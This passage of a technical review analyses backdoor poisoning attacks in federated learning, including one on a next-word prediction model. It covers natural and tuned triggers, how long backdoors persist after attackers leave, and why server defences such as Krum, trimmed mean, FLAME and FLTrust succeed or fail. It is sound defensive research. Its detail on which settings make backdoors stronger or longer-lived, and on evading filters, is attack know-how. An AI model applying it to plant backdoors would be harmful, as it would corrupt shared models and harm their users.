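The hit rate was higher in all eight comparisons when the pattern's colour was closer to the target class, which meant white for the blond target and black for the black target. Herath and colleagues put the advantage at roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, although the differences in their tables range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest difference comes from the black mask in the defended setting, where the results varied too much for the average to be reliable.

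The direction of the effect is convincing, but its cause is less clear. A model that recognises blond hair partly by light pixels may be more likely to predict "blond" for a face with a white mask, even without poisoning. The paper doesn't give hit rates for the same masks and sunglasses on an unpoisoned model, so we can't tell whether the matching colour helps the network learn the backdoor or only adds a bias that was already there. The margin model can't distinguish between these explanations.

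Hair colour is also an unusually favourable task for such a test, because the label is itself a colour. The advantage could be much smaller for an attacker who targets "bird" on CIFAR-10, because a bird can be almost any colour and so there is no obvious one to match.

### Sunglasses and a blue cap

A natural object can replace the artificial pattern. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses on the celebrity photographs, with "black hair" as the target label. In a second task, they used a small blue cap above stop signs from GTSRB to try to make the model classify them as a different sign. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Each malicious client held 300 edited photographs in the first task and 100 edited stop signs in the second.

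The SABLE paper compared ordinary backdoor training with its own method, which also trains the model to represent the edited and original versions of an image differently and keeps the malicious update close to the global model. Both worked well with plain averaging.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | SABLE |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 77.2 ± 4.8% | 81.3 ± 6.3% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 91.6 ± 2.7% | 91.7 ± 1.9% |
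| Stop signs, VGG-16 | 96.6 ± 6.2% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |

Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat. Their experiments don't establish this, because they compare two training methods using the same natural triggers and include no corner patch. SABLE's larger advantages, which appeared with some of the defences, are therefore evidence about the training method, not about sunglasses as a trigger.

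The hit rates also can't be compared with the 58.2% that a plain square reached in Dao's CIFAR-10 test. In the sunglasses test, a quarter of the clients were malicious and took part in every round, while Dao's attacker controlled a tenth of the clients, which took part only when the server picked them. The stop-sign test is also narrower than usual because it measures success on one class of sign rather than on every class except the target.

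Neither of the two 2026 papers overturns the results with corner patches, but they add that an attacker doesn't need an artificial pattern, which makes a backdoor easier to use in front of a camera. The disadvantage is that natural objects also appear without the attacker's involvement. Honest clients may have correctly labeled photographs of people in sunglasses, and training on those would work against the backdoor. People who know nothing of the attack would also trigger the backdoor by wearing sunglasses, and someone might notice.

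### Patterns tuned to the model

The hit rate rose most when attackers adjusted the pattern to the model. Dao and colleagues compared a fixed square with two attacks that do this, A3FL and IBA. All three were tested under plain averaging, with the same clients, fraction of malicious clients and poisoning ratio. The figures are success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Pattern | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
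|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| IBA | 100.0% | 97.6% |

A3FL's pattern and the fixed one both covered 25 pixels on CIFAR-10, so size doesn't explain A3FL's lead of almost 39 percentage points there. The model starts with no association between a fixed square and the target label, so the malicious clients have to train that association from scratch. A tuned pattern already resembles the features the model uses to recognise the target class, so poisoning doesn't have to change the model as much.

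On CIFAR-10, IBA's pattern has a hit rate of up to 60% before any poisoning, about the same as the fixed square achieved after 300 rounds of attack. Much of IBA's final 100% may therefore come from the pattern itself.

Tuning didn't always help. On FEMNIST, A3FL did slightly worse than the plain square. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images leave too little room to find a good pattern, but IBA still reached 97.6% on the same images, so this can't be the whole reason. Tuning also makes the attack harder to run, because the malicious clients have to keep agreeing on a changing pattern, and with IBA the extra computation could delay the round.

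Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* that handmade patches have a limited success rate because the attacker designs them independently of the model. The CIFAR-10 column fits that claim, but the limit isn't fixed, since the same plain square reached 99.4% when Dao's attackers enlarged their updates. Hao and colleagues use a tuned pattern that covers the entire image and changes each pixel only slightly. They also report a 77.39% success rate for what they call a zero-shot attack, which transfers a finished trigger. If the receiving model was never poisoned, it has no backdoor, and that figure measures how well the pattern fools an ordinary model.

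## How do training time and the end of the attack change the hit rate?

The attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of passes a malicious client makes over its own data before sending an update (local epochs) and with the number of rounds in which malicious clients take part (the attack window), but only up to a limit. After the attack ends, honest clients may go on training the model by themselves for hundreds of rounds. This usually lowers the ASR, sometimes within a few dozen rounds and sometimes hardly at all.

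### Passes over the malicious client's data

Lian and colleagues ran trials to choose how many passes malicious clients should make over their data in each round. Honest clients made two. In the trials, four malicious clients trained on the whole trigger with two, four or six passes, and the researchers chose the lowest number that brought the ASR to 90%. Two passes were enough on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and GTSRB needed four. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 72.7% with two passes, 81.5% with four and 83.8% with six. None reached 90%, so they used six.

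In the toy model of margins, those three CIFAR-10 rates correspond to pushes of about 6.2, 6.8 and 7.0. The step from four passes to six therefore added about a third as much as the step from two to four. This makes sense if the client's own model has nearly finished learning the trigger by then, so that averaging is what limits the attack. (Each figure comes from a single run, so the last difference could be chance.)

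Split triggers need more passes on the small convolutional networks. With two passes, 12 of the 20 models attacked with split triggers had an ASR below 80% when the attack ended. With four or six passes, the split attack succeeded in at least four of every five runs. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its average ASR and that of the same attackers using the whole trigger.

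| Local passes | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −56.1 | −53.8 |
| 4 | −11.2 | +0.3 |
| 6 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

Six training passes take three times as long as two on the same phone, and Dao and colleagues note that a real server may stop waiting for slow clients. An attacker could avoid this problem by training on faster hardware.

### A toy model of building up and fading

A second toy model shows what happens from round to round. Let δ(t) be the trigger's push towards the target label in the global model after t rounds. Honest training removes a share λ (lambda) of it in each round, and the malicious updates add an amount p:

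δ(t+1) = (1 − λ) δ(t) + p

Suppose, for illustration rather than as measurements, that λ = 0.02 and p = 0.2. The push grows by almost 0.2 per round at the start, when there is little to remove. Honest training removes more as the push grows. At δ = 10, it removes 2% of 10, which equals the 0.2 that the attackers add, so growth stops. The push reaches 9 after about 114 rounds. If the attackers then leave, p becomes zero and the push halves about every 34 rounds.

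The table shows the ASR for these values under the margin model, ASR = Φ((δ − 5)/2). The last column is for an attack half as strong (p = 0.1).

| Time | δ | ASR | ASR with p halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rounds into the attack | 4.0 | 30% | 7% |
| 50 rounds | 6.4 | 75% | 18% |
| 100 rounds | 8.7 | 97% | 37% |
| 300 rounds, attack ends | 10.0 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 honest rounds later | 8.2 | 94% | 32% |
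| 34 honest rounds later | 5.0 | 51% | 11% |
| 50 honest rounds later | 3.6 | 25% | 6% |
| 100 honest rounds later | 1.3 | 3% | 2% |

The ASR is almost at its maximum after 100 rounds, so the remaining 200 rounds of the attack add very little. In the first ten honest rounds after the attack ends, the push falls by almost a fifth, but the ASR falls by only 5 percentage points because the trigger was stronger than most images required. The ASR drops another 44 points over the next 24 rounds, so the backdoor would wrongly appear durable if measurement stopped after the first ten.

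Halving p halves the level at which the push stops growing, from 10 to 5, and the hit rate stays at 50% however long the attack lasts. A longer attack can't make up for updates that are too weak or too rare. A weak attack's hit rate also starts to fall as soon as the attack ends, because its push was no larger than that rate required.

### One long window or one short one

Lian's group compared two schedules with the same expected number of malicious updates. Either the server picked clients at random for 200 rounds, or all four malicious clients took part in every round for 20 rounds. Honest clients then trained alone for 100 rounds. Each cell gives the ASR when the attack ended and after those 100 rounds, for four attackers with the whole trigger.

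| Image set and network | Spread over 200 rounds | Packed into 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 92.0%, then 67.3% | 95.8%, then 30.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 94.4%, then 79.3% | 98.5%, then 43.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 97.8%, then 96.1% | 99.8%, then 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0%, then 53.2% | 92.0%, then 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1%, then 60.8% | 87.6%, then 35.1% |

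In every row, the short, intense attack had a higher hit rate than the long attack when the attacks ended, but a lower one 100 rounds later. If the margin model is roughly right, the push on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 had a half-life of about 200 rounds after the long attack and about 105 rounds after the short one.

The recursion wrongly predicts that the packed attack should be stronger at both times, because honest training has less time to weaken the backdoor before the attack ends. It assumes that the backdoor is a single number that always fades at the same rate. During a long window, honest training keeps removing the parts of the backdoor that conflict with it while the attackers keep adding to the rest, so the surviving parts may be the ones that honest training hardly changes. A simpler explanation is that the model had 180 more rounds to settle, so the honest updates that followed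 were smaller. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, also found that spreading an attack out made the backdoor last longer, on all three of their image sets. They used a split trigger with four malicious clients and distributed the same number of stamped pixels over 14 poisoned updates instead of four. Using 14 different clients for the 14 updates had no clear additional benefit. However, the extra updates were enlarged, so the spread-out attack was also stronger in total.

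### Attacking early or late

How much of a backdoor honest training removes depends on how far the model had been trained when the backdoor was planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with a next-word prediction model trained for 10,000 rounds. The backdoor made it finish the phrase "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They planted it with a single enlarged update at various points in training. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon faded, while those planted after about round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

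They attribute this to the honest updates, which add up and overwrite the backdoor early in training but mostly cancel out later. In the recursion, λ is large at first and shrinks as the model converges.

Liu's group saw the same with pixel patterns. When they attacked before the model had converged, the attack success rate was lower and faded faster on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The model's ordinary accuracy also improved slowly on CIFAR-10. They therefore waited until round 314 to attack on CIFAR-10 and round 154 on GTSRB. On MNIST, which networks learn very quickly, they could start in round 2.

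Most published figures on how long a backdoor persists come from attacks on models that had converged or nearly converged, which favours the attacker. Attacking this late is still realistic against a service that keeps training its model after release, because such a model is near convergence most of the time.

The backdoor from a late single-shot attack doesn't always fade smoothly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran the model for 95 rounds after one enlarged update. The backdoor's success rate jumped and then gradually declined, but on CIFAR-10 it first dropped and recovered. They attribute the drop to the malicious client's small training steps, which left its model close to the old global model, where most neighbouring models have no backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps, which moved the global model into this backdoor-free region before it moved back. Larger malicious steps avoid the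 drop but make the update more unusual. The word-prediction backdoors did not drop this way. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of that model's weights, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text.

### The server's learning rate

A higher server learning rate strengthens a fixed-pattern attack while the attack is running, but it also gives honest updates more weight. Dao and colleagues found that the backdoor therefore fades faster once the attack stops. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to plant and lasted longer.

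The recursion reproduces most of this. Doubling the server's rate roughly doubles both λ and p. The push then reaches 9 after about 56 rounds instead of 114, and halves in 17 rounds instead of 34 after the attack ends, but it still levels off at 10 because p/λ hasn't changed. If real training works similarly, a higher rate could raise the ASR in a 300-round window only because the attack at the lower rate hadn't finished building up. The 58.2% that the fixed pattern reached on CIFAR-10 may therefore be lower than what such an attack could reach with more rounds.

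Dao's group recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise between resisting the attack and recovering from it. They base this on one comparison with a fixed pattern and plain averaging. The best rate should depend on how long attacks last, because a low rate protects a model against a brief attack, while a high rate clears the backdoor sooner after a long one, provided the malicious clients have gone.

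### Why honest training weakens the backdoor

Honest clients never train against the trigger directly, but they do have trucks, and a stamped truck is still mostly a truck. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested which honest images matter. They planted a backdoor on CIFAR-10 that made the model classify cars in front of a striped wall as birds, and assumed an attacker strong enough to replace the global model completely. Then they removed certain classes from the honest clients' data:

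- Without ordinary cars, the backdoor lasted much longer.
- Without birds, it faded sooner.
- Removing other images made very little difference.

Dai and Li call the ordinary cars "interferers", because they look like the poisoned images but have a different label. Training on them pulls the model back towards predicting "car". Dai and Li call the birds "facilitators". Training on birds presumably maintains the features that the backdoor uses to produce its label.

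A pixel trigger that works on images of any class has many more interferers, because every honest image outside the target class is one. A server therefore can't get honest clients to train without them. The car experiment used only seven poisoned photographs and no stamp, so the effect may differ in size for pixel triggers. Dao and colleagues similarly explain why fixed patterns fade. They say the model has memorised a link between one pattern and one label, and each correctly labeled photograph strengthens the competing link between natural features and the true label.

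In the same experiments, a larger share of poisoned images in the malicious client's batches made the backdoor weaker on average and shorter-lived. A model trained on too few ordinary cars doesn't learn what distinguishes them from the poisoned ones, so later training on ordinary cars undoes more of the backdoor.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain why a backdoor fades by considering one that depends on a single weight having a high value. If the main task also uses that weight, an honest update may lower it in any round, so the chance that it is still high shrinks as rounds pass. If the main task doesn't use the weight, the backdoor can stay.

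The results of Lian's group on fully connected networks fit this, since honest training barely changes the weights such a network applies to the black corner of an MNIST image. After the 200-round attack and 100 honest rounds, the ASR on MNIST had fallen from 99.3% to 97.5% in the fully connected network, and from 92.0% to 67.3% in the small convolutional network, whose filters slide across the whole image.

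### How long does it last?

A common measure of persistence is lifespan, the number of honest rounds during which the ASR stays above 50%. Dao's group trained for 300 honest rounds after their attack. With plain averaging, the fixed pattern's lifespan was 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on FEMNIST, although the ASR at the end of the attack was higher on FEMNIST (65.2% against 58.2%).

On CIFAR-10, the hit rate fell from 58.2% to 50% in 263 rounds. In the margin model, this would give the push a half-life of more than 2,000 rounds, compared with about 230 for FEMNIST. The CIFAR-10 estimate is very rough because the two hit rates are so close together, but it suggests that the push faded slowly, as expected at a low server learning rate.

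A high hit rate at the end of the attack doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will last. When the server used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, the same CIFAR-10 attack ended with a hit rate of 82.6%, but the backdoor lasted only 20 rounds. The global model may have changed more per round under that rule, which would make it both learn and forget the backdoor faster.

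Zhang and colleagues describe lifespan in words as the first round in which the hit rate falls below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which it is above. The two definitions agree if the rate declines smoothly. If it drops to 45% in round 20 and reaches 51% once more in round 200, the description gives a lifespan of about 20 rounds and the formula gives 200. The difference matters for an attack whose hit rate hovers around 58%. In Dao's test of robust learning rate, the late average was only 11.3%, but the lifespan was 97 rounds. A weak attack can also have a lifespan of zero without having faded. The split trigger on CIFAR-10 had a lifespan of zero because its hit rate never rose above 46.1%.

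Liu's group instead reported the ASR after a fixed number of honest rounds. Their attack gives each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of trigger pieces, the scheme that Lian's group later tested. They compared it with the ordinary split trigger after 120 honest rounds:

| Image set | Combined pieces, 14 clients | Split trigger, 4 clients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
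| GTSRB (16 largest classes) | 57.8% | 1.0% |

These figures depend on conditions that favoured the attacker. Fourteen of the 100 clients were malicious, and each sent one update multiplied by 100. The malicious clients made six passes over their data on CIFAR-10 and ten on the other two datasets, while honest clients made one or two. The server's learning rate was 0.1. Both attacks stamped the same number of pixels, but one used 14 enlarged updates and the other used four.

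Lian and colleagues used 14 attackers for both the combinations and the whole trigger. After 100 honest rounds, the combinations' hit rate was 9.1 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. Going from one attacker to 14 raised the hit rate at the same stage by 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. The combinations therefore help the backdoor last, but the extra updates probably account for much of the advantage that Liu's group measured.

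### Success during an attack is not persistence

A high ASR while malicious clients are still taking part is a poor guide to how well the backdoor will work after they leave. In the toy model, one attack has λ = 0.02 and p = 0.2, as before. A second has λ = 0.2 and p = 2, so honest training removes ten times as much per round and the attackers add ten times as much. Both level off at δ = 10 with an ASR of 99%. Ten honest rounds after the attack stops, the first backdoor still works on 94% of images and the second on about 2%.

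Lian's group calls success during continued poisoning "exposure, not persistence". Twelve of the 19 studies in the group's review reported no period of honest training after the attack, so their results can't show whether the backdoor lasted. The difference matters most for an attacker who controls a few phones for a short time, because one who can keep sending malicious updates until the model is released doesn't need the backdoor to last without them.

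### Attacks designed to last

Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to put the backdoor into weights that honest clients rarely change much. On a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, the backdoor's hit rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues report that Neurotoxin roughly doubled how long backdoors lasted across their tests. Their image tests used mislabeled or unusual photographs, not a stamped pattern. Dao and colleagues found that the Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which could overstate how well it works on new images.

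Dai and Li's attack, Chameleon, is designed to make the model's internal representation of a stamped truck less like that of a truck and more like that of a bird. This should reduce the interference from honest clients' truck images and increase the help from their bird images. In tests that included pixel patterns, backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as with earlier attacks. Earlier attacks faded quickly in deeper networks, while Chameleon was less sensitive to the choice of network.

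Later tests on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pattern were less favourable. Dao's group found that the benefit of both methods depends on whether the malicious clients train on the same data, as they usually had in earlier experiments. With different datasets, each client picks out different weights or learns different features. Their updates then point in different directions and together cover more of the model, including parts that honest clients change, so the backdoor is easier to forget. This limits an attacker who only uses the photographs already on each device. But an attacker who fully controls the clients could send them all the same images, so shared data is a plausible assumption for a well-organised attack.

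Lian and colleagues tried their own version of Neurotoxin with a single attacker, and it did slightly worse than an ordinary attack in all six combinations of image set and network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its ASR fell from about 43% to 13% over 100 honest rounds, while the ordinary attack's fell from 51.5% to 17.2%. Their version therefore didn't slow the fading in this test, though they caution that it may not be as good as the carefully tuned original.

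Changing the trigger may prolong a backdoor more than changing where it is stored. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned a trigger to maximise the difference between the model's outputs for a stamped image and the original. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with the FLAME defence running on the server, and removed the attackers after 400 rounds. The tuned trigger's success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 honest rounds, while the rates for Neurotoxin and a fixed pattern gradually declined.

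The comparison with the fixed pattern is weak because, in the main results of Wang and colleagues, that pattern succeeded only about 9% of the time on CIFAR-10, with or without FLAME, so there was almost no backdoor for later training to erase. It is also unclear how much of the tuned trigger's durability comes from the poisoning. Like IBA's pattern, the trigger may work partly without poisoning, and to that extent honest training has no backdoor to erase. The paper reports no test of the trigger on an unpoisoned model.

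## Can the server filter out or weaken the malicious updates?

A server that can see each client's update can usually stop a single enlarged malicious update, because it stands out. Repeated malicious updates of ordinary size are much harder to remove. The best filters have cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a plain pixel pattern to between about 1% and 12%, but some of the same filters failed badly in other tests, and several defences made the backdoor stronger. The defences also reduce accuracy, reject honest clients or weaken privacy.

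### Limiting the size of an update

Let Δ_i be client i's update and ‖Δ_i‖ its length. Norm clipping shortens every update that is longer than a limit C:

clipped update = Δ_i × min(1, C/‖Δ_i‖)

With C = 5, the server leaves an update of length 4 unchanged and shrinks an update of length 6 to 5. If the attacker enlarges the length-6 update to 600, the server still shrinks it to 5, so the attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update beyond C.

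In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, clipping cut the success rate of the single-shot attack, which sends enlarged updates, from 99.4% to 0.0%. Against the multi-shot attack, whose updates are of ordinary size, it only cut the rate from 58.2% to 48.9%. On FEMNIST, clipping didn't help against the multi-shot attack.

After clipping, the server often also adds noise, a small random number for every weight, which researchers hope will blur what remains of the backdoor. Lian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients out of 100, all training on the whole trigger. They set C to the median length of honest updates, about 4.8. The ASR fell from 87.0% to 71.5%. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.0005 per weight and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in a trial run. Ten times as much noise lowered it by 16.1 points.

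Adding random noise is a poorly targeted defense, as a rough calculation shows. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise of 0.0005 on each moves the model by 0.0005 × √11,000,000 ≈ 1.7 in a random direction. One clipped malicious update, averaged with nine others, moves it by at most 0.48. The noise is larger overall, but it is spread evenly over 11 million directions, so it typically moves the model by only 0.0005 along the attacker's direction, about a thousandth of the malicious update's maximum.

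### Averages that ignore extremes

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that outliers can't drag far. The median takes the middle value for each weight. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The geometric median, used in a method called RFA, treats each update as a point in space and finds the point z that minimises

Σ ‖Δ_i − z‖

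Each client's update pulls z towards itself with the same force at any distance, so enlarging an update does not strengthen its pull.

Suppose that seven clients report their changes to one weight, in thousandths. The six honest changes are −4, −3, −1, 1, 2 and 5, which average zero. The malicious client reports 4. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end removes −4 and 5, both honest, and averages the other five:

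(−3 − 1 + 1 + 2 + 4)/5 = 0.6

The plain average is 4/7 = 0.57, so trimming made the result slightly worse. If the attacker enlarges the change to 400, the plain average rises to 57.1, while the trimmed mean drops −4 and 400 and comes to 0.8.

### The most central update

Krum, another rule from before 2018, doesn't average at all. It looks for the update that has the closest neighbours and uses that one alone. Each update's score is

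score(i) = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖², summed over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

where n is the number of updates and f the number of malicious ones that the server expects. The lowest score wins.

In the example, n = 7 and f = 1, so each update has four neighbours. The honest change of 2 has neighbours at 1, 4, −1 and 5, so its score is 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 23. The malicious change of 4 scores 1 + 4 + 9 + 25 = 39. No other client scores below 26, so Krum picks 2. If the attacker sends 400, that update's score exceeds 600,000 and Krum picks −1.

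| Rule | Result with a malicious change of 4 | Result when it is enlarged to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.57 | 57.1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 2 | −1 |

A real server applies Krum to whole updates with millions of weights, not to one weight at a time. Krum keeps only one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum keeps several of the best-scoring updates and averages them.

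### Why trimmed mean and Krum trade places

Dao and colleagues tested these rules against the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, with ten malicious clients out of 100. The figures are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack window.

| Server's rule | Multi-shot ASR | Single-shot ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 23.3% |
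| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

The trimmed mean behaves as in the worked example. Enlarged values are the extremes, so the rule drops them. Ordinary malicious values lie within the range of honest ones, so the rule keeps them and sometimes drops honest values instead. That alone would hardly raise the ASR from 58.2% to 82.6%. The rest of the increase may come from the global model taking larger steps in each round.

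Krum does well in the multi-shot test because it keeps only the most central of the ten updates and discards the rest. Training on stamped images evidently moves a malicious update far enough from the centre that Krum usually discards it, but not far enough for trimming to remove it.

Krum's failure in the single-shot test is harder to explain. Dao's group argue that the enlarged updates lie close to one another, so Krum wrongly treats them as the consensus. Under Krum's formula, this can happen only if the malicious updates outnumber the honest ones. Suppose four malicious clients send changes of 400, 410, 420 and 430, and three honest clients send −1, 1 and 2. Of its four nearest neighbours, each malicious client has three that are close and one that is distant, while each honest client has two of each, so Krum picks 400. With three malicious clients and four honest ones, Krum picks an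 honest client's update.

All ten of the attacker's clients in this test took part in the attacking round, but the paper doesn't report how many honest clients joined them. If malicious clients were in the majority, dropping a few extreme values shouldn't have protected the trimmed mean. On FEMNIST, Krum held the same attack to 0.6%, so its failure on CIFAR-10 looks like a result of that round rather than a general weakness against enlarged updates. Any mistake Krum makes does a lot of damage, though, because a malicious update it selects counts for the whole round instead of a tenth of it.

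Multi-Krum reached 12.2% in the multi-shot test. Dao's group gave it an advantage by supplying the true number of malicious updates in each round. It rejected exactly that many updates and picked the right ones 83% of the time.

The result was very different in a test with more regular participation, where Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) used IID data and 20 clients, four of them malicious, and appears to have had every client take part in every round. Under Multi-Krum, a BadNets-style pattern on CIFAR-10 succeeded 81.1% of the time when malicious clients stamped 30% of their images and 97.5% when they stamped half. Under plain averaging, the rates were 51.6% and 67.6%.

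One possible reason is that four clients with similar data and the same trigger send similar updates, which gives them good scores. This fits the split-trigger results, where each malicious client trained on a different piece of the pattern and Multi-Krum held the ASR to between 2% and 4%. But on CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum also held the ASR for the whole pattern to about 1.5%, so similarity can't be the full explanation.

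### Similar updates and disagreeing signs

FoolsGold starts from the idea that malicious clients resemble each other more than honest ones do, because they share a goal. It measures resemblance by the cosine of the angle between two updates,

cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) = (Δ_i · Δ_j)/(‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_j‖)

which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles. A client whose update closely matches somebody else's gets a lower weight in the average.

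FoolsGold looks for clients that send similar updates, so checking a single round works only if that round includes more than one malicious client. When a server picks 10 of 100 clients and ten of the 100 are malicious, about 41% of rounds contain exactly one. The original method compares clients' histories over many rounds to address this. In tests by Dao and colleagues, the attack success rate with FoolsGold was still 86.5% in the multi-shot attack and 100% in the single-shot one. These figures may partly reflect poor settings, since a model trained with FoolsGold and no attacker reached only 10.2% accuracy. Xu and colleagues got 89.5% accuracy with it, but the backdoor still worked on about 69% of stamped images.

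Robust learning rate (RLR) looks at signs instead. For each weight, every client votes for an increase (+1) or a decrease (−1). The server adds up the votes and sets its learning rate for that weight:

η_j = η if |Σ sign(Δ_i,j)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

Suppose there are ten clients and the threshold θ is 4. If the clients vote eight to two, the total is 6, which is above the threshold, so the server applies the average as usual. If they vote six to four, the total is only 2, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average. The rule is based on the assumption that when clients disagree about a weight, an attacker is pushing it.

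Honest clients with different kinds of data also disagree, so the rule undoes a good deal of honest learning. In Dao's tests, RLR held the single-shot attack to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and both attacks to 0.2% on FEMNIST, and the multi-shot attack on CIFAR-10 to a late average of 11.3%. But a model trained from scratch with it reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. (The table with these accuracies doesn't name its dataset. FoolsGold's 10.2%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes, points to CIFAR-10.)

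Xu's group found a smaller drop in accuracy with IID data and full participation, from 89.5% to 79.2%, and an ASR of about 2%. Their paper overstates another drawback of RLR. It reports that the share of stamped images still classified correctly averaged 49.7 points lower than with Xu's own method, but the average printed for RLR is the one for plain averaging, apparently copied by mistake. RLR's six individual results average 75.3%, so the true gap is about 10 points. On CIFAR-100, RLR failed against the whole pattern, with an ASR above 96%.

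### Grouping the updates

Clustering defences sort the updates into groups and reject those outside the main one. FLAME works in three steps:

1. It computes the distance 1 − cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) for every pair of clients, looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them, and discards the rest.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length.
3. It averages them and adds noise in proportion to that length.

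DeepSight also clusters the models, but it first checks each one for signs of what the client trained on, such as changes in the output layer that suggest an unusual mix of labels.

With the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 84.2% under FLAME and 68.2% under DeepSight, both higher than the 58.2% without a defence. The filters' detection results may explain why. The paper reports each filter's precision (the share of rejected updates that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious updates that it rejected). In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of the updates were malicious on average (1.5 out of ten). We can use these figures to estimate the malicious share of the updates that each filter accepted.

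| Filter | Precision | Recall | Estimated malicious share after filtering | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 3% | 12.2% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 12% | 39.0% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 13% | 51.9% |
| No filter | – | – | 15% | 58.2% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 17% | 68.2% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 23% | 84.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | about 70% | 81.6% |

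(RFLBAT clusters simplified versions of the updates. FLDetector compares each client's update with a prediction from its earlier ones. BackdoorIndicator trains an extra task into the global model and checks how each client's training affects it.)

The attack success rate (ASR) rises almost in step with the estimated share. FLAME rejected about four of the ten updates in such a round, nearly all of them honest, which gave the remaining malicious clients more influence than they would have had without it. BackdoorIndicator caught two thirds of the malicious updates, but only by rejecting nearly every update.

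The ranking changes on FEMNIST, where DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates with a precision of 58.1%. Multi-Krum caught only 26.3%, even though it was again given the number of malicious updates. Dao's group call Multi-Krum the best detector, but that holds only for CIFAR-10. They don't report the ASR for these filters on FEMNIST.

*MARS* (2025), a newer clustering method, scores every neuron in a client's model by how strongly it seems to serve a backdoor. The server keeps the highest scores from each layer and uses them to split the clients into two groups. If the groups are similar, it accepts every client. Otherwise, it accepts only the group with the lower scores. FLAME often rejects honest clients in rounds without an attacker, and *MARS* should avoid this.

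### Comparing updates with trusted data

The defences so far compare clients with each other. FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own. The server trains on a small set of clean images and obtains its own update, Δ_0. Each client receives a trust score, which is zero if its update points away from the server's:

T_i = max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ_0))

The server rescales every update to the length of Δ_0 and averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

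A malicious update can still score well, because the malicious client also trains on ordinary images. Suppose a model has three weights and Δ_0 = (3, 4, 0). A malicious client that learns the ordinary task equally well and puts its backdoor into the third weight might send (3, 4, 5), whose cosine with Δ_0 is 25/(5 × 7.07) = 0.71. An honest client with unusual photographs might send (3, −1, 0), which scores only 0.32. Rescaling shortens the malicious update from 7.07 to 5, but half of its squared length still comes from the backdoor weight.

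This fits what Lian and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. With 100 clean images on the server, FLTrust let through the 63.5% of malicious updates that scored above zero, yet it cut the ASR from 87.0% to 20.6%. Much of that reduction seems to have come from lower weights and shorter updates.

Other tests were less encouraging. *FedBAP* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, reports nine results for FLTrust on IID data, against BadNets and two other attacks. The backdoor succeeded more than 60% of the time in eight of the nine. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested trust-based defences on network traffic records rather than images. On one dataset they reduced a strong backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%, and on another the same trigger defeated all of them. The defences mainly forced the attacker to use a larger trigger, which is easier to notice.

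### Why did FLAME fail in one test and work in another?

Lian and colleagues tested four defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under random selection. The table gives the results after 200 rounds for four attackers with the whole trigger. The clean accuracy without a defence comes from a repeat of the same runs.

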